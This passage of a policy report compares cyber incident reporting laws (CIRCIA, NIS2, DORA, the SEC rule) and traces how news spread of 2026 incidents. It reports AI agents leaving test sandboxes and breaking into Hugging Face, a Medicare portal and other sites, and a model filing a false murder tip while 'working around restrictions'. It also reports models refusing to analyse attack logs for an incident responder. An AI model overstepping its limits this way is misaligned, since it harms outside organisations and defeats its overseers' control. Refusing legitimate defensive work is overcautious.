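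The description of CIPAC is probably too generous. Section 871 lets the secretary exempt a committee from the rules on open meetings, but it does not let the secretary block lawsuits or set aside antitrust law, which would normally take an act of Congress. Companies may have come to regard closed meetings as legal protection because a remark that no outsider hears is unlikely to start a lawsuit. ANCHOR-CI rests on the same section, so the secretary can give its councils the same exemption. A company that wants immunity for what its executives tell officials, however, has to look to the Sharing Act, which has narrow definitions and another expiry date ahead.

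Weiss's underlying point still holds after this correction. Executives decide what to say based on how protected they think they are, and for more than a year they had no such forum.

### The decline of the automated feed

The Sharing Act required Homeland Security to build a channel through which firms could send indicators to the government. The result, Automated Indicator Sharing, opened in 2016 and is free to use. A participating firm's software submits an indicator, and the system passes it to the other participants in machine-readable form. The Act's protections cover all of this sharing, so the programme is close to a test of what those protections achieve.

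DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the numbers for each year.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

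Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, and the number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. The number of indicators dropped by 93% in two years and then recovered, with a single participant largely responsible for each change. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing in 2022 because of security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the feed's public collection and 83% of its federal one. All the other participants together contributed at most about 2.3 million indicators. The free-rider models predict roughly this pattern, in which one member does most of the reporting, though here the large contributor was passing on data from its own customers.

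The inspector general blamed weak recruitment by CISA, which in 2025 was still working on a strategy that the previous review had asked for. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes an earlier review of 2019 and 2020, the feed's best years, which had already found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". An analyst can do little with an address without knowing who used it or for what. The private participants interviewed for the 2025 review called the feed useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants approached gave any feedback.

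The Act was in force, with the same protections, throughout the decline, so legal protection alone did not keep firms in the feed. The ten-firm example suggests one reason. Even if reporting costs a firm only 0.5, it loses by taking part when each report is worth 0.05 to each recipient, because the nine reports it receives from the others are worth only 0.45 in total. This holds however much the firm values future benefits. A law can reduce the cost of sharing, but someone still has to turn the shared data into something members want.

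The protections may still have brought in firms that would not otherwise have joined, though nobody can observe how many. Some participants are sharing centres, so one entry in the count may stand for thousands of firms. Agencies and companies also share by email, written reports and conversation. The joint review by the inspectors general found that sharing had improved overall in 2023 and 2024, while the feed was near its low point. The 35 industry groups lobbying for the law presumably consider it useful. Their members may value it mostly for the sharing it protects among themselves, which the feed's figures do not capture.

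The feed costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plan to close the feed if the Act expired, but that it expected to receive fewer indicators.

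## Reporting deadlines in cyber incident laws

Legal protection alone did not keep firms in CISA's automated feed. Congress and the European Union have also passed laws that require companies to report serious attacks within hours or days. Each of these laws sets a reporting clock, which is a time limit and the event that starts it.

When a reporting deadline falls depends on when the period starts as well as how long it is. Two laws that both allow 72 hours can produce reports a week apart if the period starts at the first sign of trouble under one and at the end of an investigation under the other. Lawmakers also have to decide who must report, which incidents are covered, what a report contains, who receives it and what protection the sender gets.

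### CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, ten months after criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline and the company shut the main fuel line to the East Coast. The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) requires an organisation to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. The organisation has 24 hours to report a ransom payment, even if the attack was too minor to need its own report. Congress barred CISA from setting a shorter deadline for incidents than 72 hours.

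CIRCIA's reporting duties do not bind companies yet. They start on dates that CISA's final rule will set, and Congress also left CISA to define which organisations and incidents they cover. CISA published its proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA at that point. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the government had not released the text, so outsiders cannot tell how far CISA has changed its proposal.

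The proposal would cover any organisation in 16 critical sectors that is too big to count as a small business, and smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports an estimated total of 316,244 organisations. An incident would count if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations, or a significant compromise through a supplier, even if it didn't affect the systems that make the organisation critical. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, describe four days of public meetings in June at which many speakers asked CISA to drop the size test. Several warned that the definition of an incident would leave the agency with too many reports of minor incidents. CISA promised no changes but repeatedly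 asked speakers for exact wording.

The law leaves out events that put a system in imminent danger without harming it, so a company that stops an intruder at the last moment has no duty to report. It can still report voluntarily, with the same protections as if reporting were required. A report about a near miss could give a better warning than one about a successful attack, because the company still has intact records and time to describe what happened.

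The phrase "reasonably believes" matters most for timing. In its proposal, CISA expected a company's technical staff, rather than its executives, to reach that belief after a preliminary analysis lasting hours, not days. Otherwise, a company could wait to report until its outside investigators finished.

A report must describe the affected systems, the flaws the attackers used, the defences in place, the attackers' methods and the effect on operations. Congress required these details only "to the extent applicable and available", so a company can leave out what it does not know. The company must then send updates promptly until it tells CISA that the incident is over. A law firm, an insurer or a sharing organisation can file on its behalf. If the company pays a ransom within the first 72 hours, one joint report can cover both the incident and the payment (Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity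 Reporting Rules are on Their Way*). CISA passes each report to the other federal agencies concerned within 24 hours.

The safe harbour gives much the same protection as the one in the 2015 Sharing Act, but it also keeps the report itself out of evidence in court. The protection from regulators does not apply where a regulator expressly accepts these reports as a way of meeting its own rules. Customers can still sue over the breach, and they can demand any document that the company would have written anyway.

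CIRCIA sets no fine for a late report. If CISA learns from the news that a company has not reported an incident, it can ask the company for an explanation. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena and have the Justice Department enforce it in court. The director may share information obtained through the subpoena with prosecutors or regulators, so a company that fails to report may lose protections it would have kept by reporting on time. State and local governments are exempt from this enforcement.

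### NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive already applies wherever a member state has written it into national law. It covers medium-sized and large organisations, roughly those with 50 or more employees, in 18 sectors. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. This test is broader than CIRCIA's because it includes harm that an incident could cause. For example, a power station operator may have to report an intruder who has reached the station's controls but touched nothing.

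The organisation sends three reports. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage and any technical signs of the intruder. A final report explaining the probable cause and the remedy is due one month after that notification. If the attack is still going on then, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due a month after it has dealt with the incident.

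The directive does not define awareness. The Commission's detailed rules for cloud companies and other digital providers treat a firm as aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident occurred. Those rules do not apply to an energy company, though its lawyers would probably use the same test.

Reports go to the national response team or another authority that the state chooses. The recipient should answer within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. The safe harbour is narrower than CIRCIA's, since the directive provides only that notifying does not increase the organisation's liability. The penalties are heavier, and for the most important organisations each state must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever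 is higher.

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass their laws, and most missed the date. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 that November, and in May 2025 it sent formal warnings to the 19 that had not yet notified it of full transposition. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, Sweden's in January 2026 and Austria's on 1 October 2026. France, Ireland, Spain, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the states that still had no such law at the end of 2025. A company with sites in several countries has therefore had to report the same attack in some of them but not in others.

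In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, a single entry point run by ENISA where companies could file the incident reports required by NIS2, the data protection law GDPR, and the EU's rules for banks. The proposal would mostly keep the laws' separate definitions and time limits, but would extend the GDPR limit from 72 to 96 hours. The entry point would open about 18 months after the package became law, so companies would have to file separately until at least about May 2027.

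### Four more clocks

| Law | Who reports | First report | What starts the clock | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, rule not final) | Operators in 16 critical sectors | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief; the payment | Prompt updates | CISA |
| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | 72 hours after awareness, then one month | National response team or authority |
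| DORA (EU, since January 2025) | Financial firms | 4 hours, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Classifying the incident as major | 72 hours after the first report, then one month | Financial supervisor |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, reporting since 11 September 2026) | Makers of hardware and software | 24 hours | Awareness of a flaw under attack, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security | 72 hours after awareness; final report 14 days after a fix exists, or one month on for incidents | National response team and ENISA |
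| Securities rule (US, since December 2023) | Companies with publicly traded shares | Four business days | Deciding that the incident is material | Amendment with missing facts | The public |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, as introduced in November 2025) | Essential services, data centres, larger IT service firms | 24 hours | Awareness | 72 hours after awareness | Sector regulator and NCSC |

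The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has the shortest limit, four hours, which runs from the moment a bank classifies an incident as major. DORA also sets a limit of 24 hours from when the bank becomes aware of the incident, so that the bank cannot put off classifying it. If a bank first judges an incident minor and later upgrades it to major, the 24-hour limit does not apply and the bank has four hours from the upgrade.

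The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to disclose material cyber incidents in a public filing, which can reveal an attack while it is still under way. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. A company must decide whether it is material "without unreasonable delay" and, if so, file within four business days of that decision. The Attorney General can postpone the filing for reasons of national security or public safety. AT&T received two such postponements in 2024 after thieves took its customers' call records. Public deadlines can also help attackers. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV said it had complained to the SEC that a victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed its attack. The rule was not yet in force, but the gang had recognised that a legal duty to disclose could add to the pressure on victims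 to pay.

Unlike the other laws, the Cyber Resilience Act puts the reporting duty on the maker of a product rather than on the organisation under attack. A software company must tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its program, usually before it has a patch. In October 2023 about 50 security specialists signed an open letter warning that this would give governments a running list of unfixed flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse and thieves could steal. The final text lets the team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases. The Act also covers only flaws that attackers already use, whereas China's 48-hour rule covers any flaw a vendor learns of.

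Under CIRCIA or NIS2, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network without being directed to, the hospital would have to report the incident. The developer would have no duty to report as the source of the attack, although it would hold the records of what the agent did and might be the first to notice. The Cyber Resilience Act is a closer model for AI warning because it requires manufacturers to report. However, it leaves out most stand-alone online services and covers only products placed on the market, so it would not apply to a model still being tested.

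### One intrusion in Texas and Germany

Suppose an energy company listed in New York owns a 1,600-megawatt power station in Texas and a smaller one in Germany, and CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA has taken effect unchanged. At 9 a.m. Texas time on Monday 1 March 2027, a monitoring tool in Texas flags an administrator's login from an unusual address. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, an analyst finds the same account active on the German plant's network.

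At 6 a.m. on Wednesday the intruders lock files at both sites. Engineers in Germany shut down a generator. The Texas control room loses some of its screens, but the plant keeps running. At noon on Thursday, staff discover that the intruders copied personnel records. At 4 p.m. on Friday the executives decide that the attack is material. The company pays a ransom at 10 a.m. on Saturday.

The table takes Wednesday's locked files as the start of the incident clocks and assumes that the company recognises at once what has happened.

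| Due (Texas time) | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, 7 a.m. | Grid security incident report, under NERC's standard | E-ISAC and CISA |
| Wednesday 3 March, 7 a.m. | Form OE-417, on electrical emergencies | Department of Energy |
| Thursday 4 March, 6 a.m. | NIS2 early warning | Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI |
| Saturday 6 March, 6 a.m. | NIS2 notification | BSI |
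| Saturday 6 March, 6 a.m. | CIRCIA incident report | CISA |
| Sunday 7 March, 10 a.m. | CIRCIA ransom payment report | CISA |
| Sunday 7 March, noon | GDPR notice of the stolen records | German data protection authority |
| Thursday 11 March | Form 8-K | SEC, and through it the public |
| Saturday 3 April | Breach notice, if the records cover at least 250 Texans | Texas attorney general |
| Tuesday 6 April | NIS2 final report | BSI |

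That makes ten filings to seven recipients, not counting updates or letters to the employees whose records were stolen. Utilities may already use the Department of Energy's form for the NERC report as well, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a review published in October 2026 by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

Several of these dates could lawfully be earlier or later. On Tuesday afternoon the company knew that an intruder controlled an administrator's account in two countries. A strict reading of NIS2 would treat that as an incident that could cause severe disruption, so the early warning would be due at 2 p.m. on Wednesday instead of 6 a.m. on Thursday. A looser reading lets the company finish its assessment first. If the analyst had told the BSI on Tuesday, other German plants might have searched for the same intruder before he locked anyone's files, but even the strict reading does not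 require a report that early.

CIRCIA probably requires no report on Tuesday, since the company could argue that it faced only a threat. The reporting period should start on Wednesday morning. If the lawyers insisted that nobody could reasonably believe an incident had occurred until an outside firm confirmed the cause on Monday 8 March at 6 a.m., the report would be due five days later than otherwise, on Thursday 11 March. The NERC report is due within an hour, but only after the utility decides that the incident meets the definition, and that decision has no fixed deadline. The executives could likewise have met on Friday or the following Tuesday to decide what was material.

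The deadline for reporting a ransom payment runs from the payment itself, which happens at a recorded time that an investigator can check years later. The other deadlines depend on when somebody formed a belief or made a decision, which only the company's own messages would reveal.

### What reporting duties have produced

Utilities still report very little under NERC's standard, even though it now covers attempted break-ins. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, cites NERC's count of 16 reports in the first four years of the wider standard. None met the definition of a reportable incident, the category for actual compromises. The low count could mean that the grid was well defended or that utilities read the definitions narrowly. Ampyx Cyber thinks some utilities disclose only what they must because they worry about where the details will end up.

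The FBI's case against Hive, a ransomware gang with more than 1,500 victims, provides better evidence of underreporting because the FBI had secret access to the gang's servers from July 2022. When the FBI shut Hive down in January 2023, its director said that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. Most had no legal duty to report, so the figure is a baseline for voluntary reporting and does not show how well mandatory deadlines work.

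Companies with a duty to inform investors have also withheld information about cyber attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a hidden one was revealed. This suggests that managers hid the worse attacks, though some of the extra fall may have been a penalty for hiding them. The data predate the SEC's four-day rule. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies between $990,000 and $4 million for playing down how they were affected by the SolarWinds hack, a Russian espionage campaign discovered in 2020.

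Low thresholds and large fines lead to over-reporting. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day under GDPR in the year to January 2025, most of which data protection authorities cannot investigate. The SEC saw a milder form of over-reporting when its rule was new. Some companies filed under the new heading before deciding whether their incidents were material. In May 2024 a senior official asked companies to use a different heading for these incidents, so that investors could tell which ones were material.

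Only a few studies measure whether a duty to report reduces harm. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states before and after they adopted laws requiring companies to notify people whose data had been lost. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. These laws warned potential victims, who could cancel a card or watch an account, so the result may not apply to reports that go only to an agency.

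In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2016), Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme model a law that requires firms to report breaches to an authority. Firms in the model have little reason of their own to report, so the authority audits some of them and punishes those with unreported breaches. An audit can find a breach but cannot show whether the firm hid it or never noticed it.

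Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting a breach costs a firm €200,000 in staff time and lost business, and that the authority audits one firm in 20 each year and always detects any unreported breach. Reporting is then cheaper than concealment only if the fine exceeds €4 million. A firm that never noticed its breach faces the same 5% risk of the same fine, though no deadline could have made it report. If the authority cuts the fine to €1 million out of sympathy for such firms, the expected penalty for concealment falls to €50,000, which is less than the cost of reporting.

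Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to find a level of sanctions at which such laws leave society better off, even if reports are quite effective at reducing losses. Real investigators can establish what a firm knew somewhat better than the model's auditors can, because they can read internal emails. But if a law punishes only provable knowledge and its deadline runs from when a firm becomes aware of an incident, firms have an incentive not to look for incidents. An AI developer would have the same incentive and could monitor its agents less closely.

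### Duplicate reports and the industry's complaint

A September 2023 Department of Homeland Security report on overlapping duties found 45 federal reporting requirements in force at 22 agencies and seven more planned (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2023), in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*). Their deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). The department made eight recommendations, including a shared definition of a reportable incident and a model deadline of 72 hours. The official who led the work said agencies should get what they needed without placing "duplicative burdens on victim companies" (MeriTalk).

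GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found in July that the department had reported no progress on the eight recommendations. A forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024, and the administration had paused work under an earlier presidential memorandum while it reviewed the policy. The White House had promised streamlined rules in its March strategy but had not published a plan for carrying them out.

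GAO also made its own count of federal cybersecurity regulations and identified 117, of which 48 required companies to report incidents. Together, those 48 rules covered reports to 27 agencies. Finance had 15 of them, transport 11 and energy two. The totals overstate what any one company faces, because a rule for railways does not bind an airline. GAO acknowledged that sorting the rules took judgement and called its results a starting point.

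Industry testimony also needs careful reading. Ampyx Cyber describes a GAO panel in July 2026 at which some finance representatives said a single incident could require a report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and to the SEC within four business days. Credit unions belong to their members and do not list shares, so few organisations, if any, would owe all three. GAO chose the panel's six members from organisations that had already filed comments on the rules. Participants in GAO's previous panel complained that reporting competes with other work, though they also thought CISA's coming rule could help streamline the other reporting rules.

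Under CIRCIA, a company that must send another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time need not also report to CISA. The exemption applies only if the two agencies have signed an agreement to share reports, and CISA's proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. At the June meetings the agency promised to coordinate with other regulators but, as Fein and colleagues note, did not offer to loosen the test. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Congress could also settle the definitions by writing one reporting framework into law, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* sets out.

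### Early reports with little in them

Companies have a good case against filling in ten forms, but a weaker one against sending a single early notice. CISA estimated that its rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over the period it studied, or about $4,400 for each organisation covered. The burden would be uneven, however. Most organisations would spend a few hours reading the rule and never file a report, while a hospital locked out of its files would have to write one during the crisis.

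How much a report must contain matters more than its deadline. Since 2022, US banks have had to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious incident, but the regulators prescribe no form or contents, and a telephone call is enough. The NIS2 early warning requires nearly as little, and a duty officer can supply the information for either on the first day.

The main argument against early reports is that they are often wrong. An apparent attack may be a failed software update, and an agency that warns others too quickly will send them looking for a nonexistent intruder. CISA expects about 25,000 reports a year, or roughly 70 a day, and would have to handle them with a reduced staff. But a false alarm is easy to withdraw if only one agency has heard it, and CIRCIA already provides for updates. CISA pointed to these updates in June when companies complained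 about how much information they had to gather in 72 hours.

Long reports also carry a security risk. Speakers at the June meetings objected that CISA would hold descriptions of many companies' networks, defences and unfixed flaws in one place, much as Katie Moussouris objected to Gold Eagle's store of flaws. The worry has some basis, since hackers broke into a CISA system holding security information from chemical plants in January 2024. The agency found no evidence that they had taken anything. Fein and colleagues read CISA's comments in June as a sign that it may ask for less detail to get reports quickly.

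### What companies get back

Companies are more likely to report incidents properly if they received something useful in return for earlier reports. Under CIRCIA, CISA must immediately check each report for signs of a continuing threat and pass anonymised indicators and advice to others who might be hit. It must also publish findings every quarter and review the largest incidents for lessons. NIS2 also entitles the reporting company to a response.

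The best-documented benefits of reporting have come from the police. During its months inside Hive's servers, the FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack, which let them recover their files without paying. The FBI estimates that the keys saved victims about $130 million in ransoms. Colonial Pipeline contacted the FBI soon after it discovered its attack, and investigators traced and recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins it had paid. The ransom was worth $4.4 million when paid, but bitcoin's price had dropped by the time investigators seized the coins a month later, and the recovered coins were worth $2.3 million. Recoveries like this depend on speed because criminals move the money on. This is a strong argument for the 24-hour limit on ransom reports.

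CISA has shown that a brief tip can be enough for a useful warning. In 2023, its programme for warning organisations of ransomware before their files are locked alerted more than 1,200. Many of these warnings began with tips from security researchers who had seen little more than a sign of the intruder. Reports from victims could add to these tips. But the programme lost its key employee in late 2025, and more reports will not lead to more warnings without staff to make the calls.

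General-purpose feedback has a worse record, as the automated feed showed. On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a new form for voluntary reports that records attackers' methods in a standard vocabulary, so that analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in the agency's announcement, reported by Mascellino, that "one organization's detection is another's protection". It will be easier to check whether that holds for compulsory reports once the final rule takes effect, because CISA must then brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports it received and any known uses of them.

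## How news of AI agent incidents travelled in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI developers found that their agents had entered other organisations' computers, or acted on live websites, during tests. Few legal deadlines clearly applied, so the developers mostly decided themselves whom to tell and when. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September, lists independent researchers, the developers, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators as the sources from which the public had heard of such incidents. It does not list response teams or sharing centres.

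### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skill broke into parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July. It knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose agent it was.

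Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes changes to the company's alerts, so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack began on a Saturday, which may have delayed the company's response. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with two of Anthropic's models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used a Chinese model without that restriction.

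On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact a day earlier. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about one of the company's own tests. The next day staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and said that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. The two companies had not realised until then that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

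Notice came nine days after the intrusion began, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to the same kind of test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a service on the research network had crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

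On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software that crashed, about the flaw involved. The news travelled by the usual route for software flaws and within a day reached JFrog, which could fix it. There was no such route for news that agents were acting together outside the limits of a test. OpenAI's own incident leaders had not yet understood how significant that activity was, so they had little to pass on.

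Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details from OpenAI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Five days later, Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* contrasted the two companies' disclosures. OpenAI published its full report later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

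### The Medicare statistics portal

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search billions of past training and test runs. In one of them, an agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some data that was not public. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

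Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

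OpenAI emailed its report to an address where members of the public could send tips about security problems, which critics have loosely called a general public inbox. It reported its own agent's break-in much as an outside researcher would report a bug. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They opened the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, more than 35 hours after it arrived, and began testing after the weekend. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed that the flaw existed. Anyone else who found it could have used it during the 88 days since the breach.

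The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, says Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered them 12 days earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then.

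Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, Australian time (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The delay is usually given as 84 days, but it was 83. The higher figure seems to combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

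In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. It explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is believable, since companies often wait until they are sure, but after a month OpenAI sent an email of five paragraphs. An early warning of the kind NIS2 requires would have needed only a sentence or two, and Services Australia could have started looking for the flaw in August.

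Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had by then notified Australia of a sixth government site.

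### Tests run with outside laboratories

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July also prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. PBS reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs for cases where models had reached the Internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, and announced them on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the Internet.

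Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident. All four had occurred in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. The first, narrower search had found three of the four incidents, presumably because staff knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. Anthropic took only nine days to look and publish.

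Less is public about Google's case. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They don't say whether the two months began with the intrusions or when Google learned of them. They also give no date for any notice to the three companies, so Google may have warned them promptly and delayed only the public disclosure.

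OpenAI likewise discussed an episode it called the "wiki incident" only after a Reuters story. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain why companies disagree about which events to report, but not why OpenAI didn't discuss this one until a journalist asked.

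### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on a wider range of unintended actions, including its model's visa applications to the State Department.

The most awkward case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site for tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might know something about a case. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)).

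Philadelphia police had not known about the false murder tip from Anthropic's Claude. They later found it in the tip site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They still objected on principle, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they also criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. The delay was 81 days, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time and notified the police one to two weeks after finding out.

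Anthropic said most of the behaviour in its report was "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It promised to change its training. It also said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

The July review had probably missed the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic was searching for models that had got out of sealed environments, whereas this model was supposed to be on the open web. A review of past logs can find only the kinds of event that reviewers have thought to look for.

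### Where the time went

The table gives the dates, with days since the start of the event in brackets. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts above.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by developer | Notice to victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face (5); 21 July by OpenAI (10) |
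| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | Same email | 24 September (97) |
| Anthropic: outside partner's tests | From April | Late July for the first three | — | — | 30 July (at least 91) |
| Google: outside laboratory's tests | — | — | — | — | After nearly two months |
| Anthropic: State Department forms | May and August | — | By 9 October | Same notice | 9 October (at least 131 after the May filings) |
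| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September (about 70) | 7 October (81) | Same notice; White House also briefed | 9 October (83) |

Where there are enough dates to measure the delay, detection accounts for most of it. OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case to notice the breach, and Anthropic took about 70 of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case. In the Hugging Face case, detection took all nine days, because OpenAI gave notice on the day it made the connection. People noticed the 1988 worm within hours and the difficulties came after that, but most of the victims in 2026 had noticed nothing, and the developers did not search their records until an incident elsewhere gave them a reason to.

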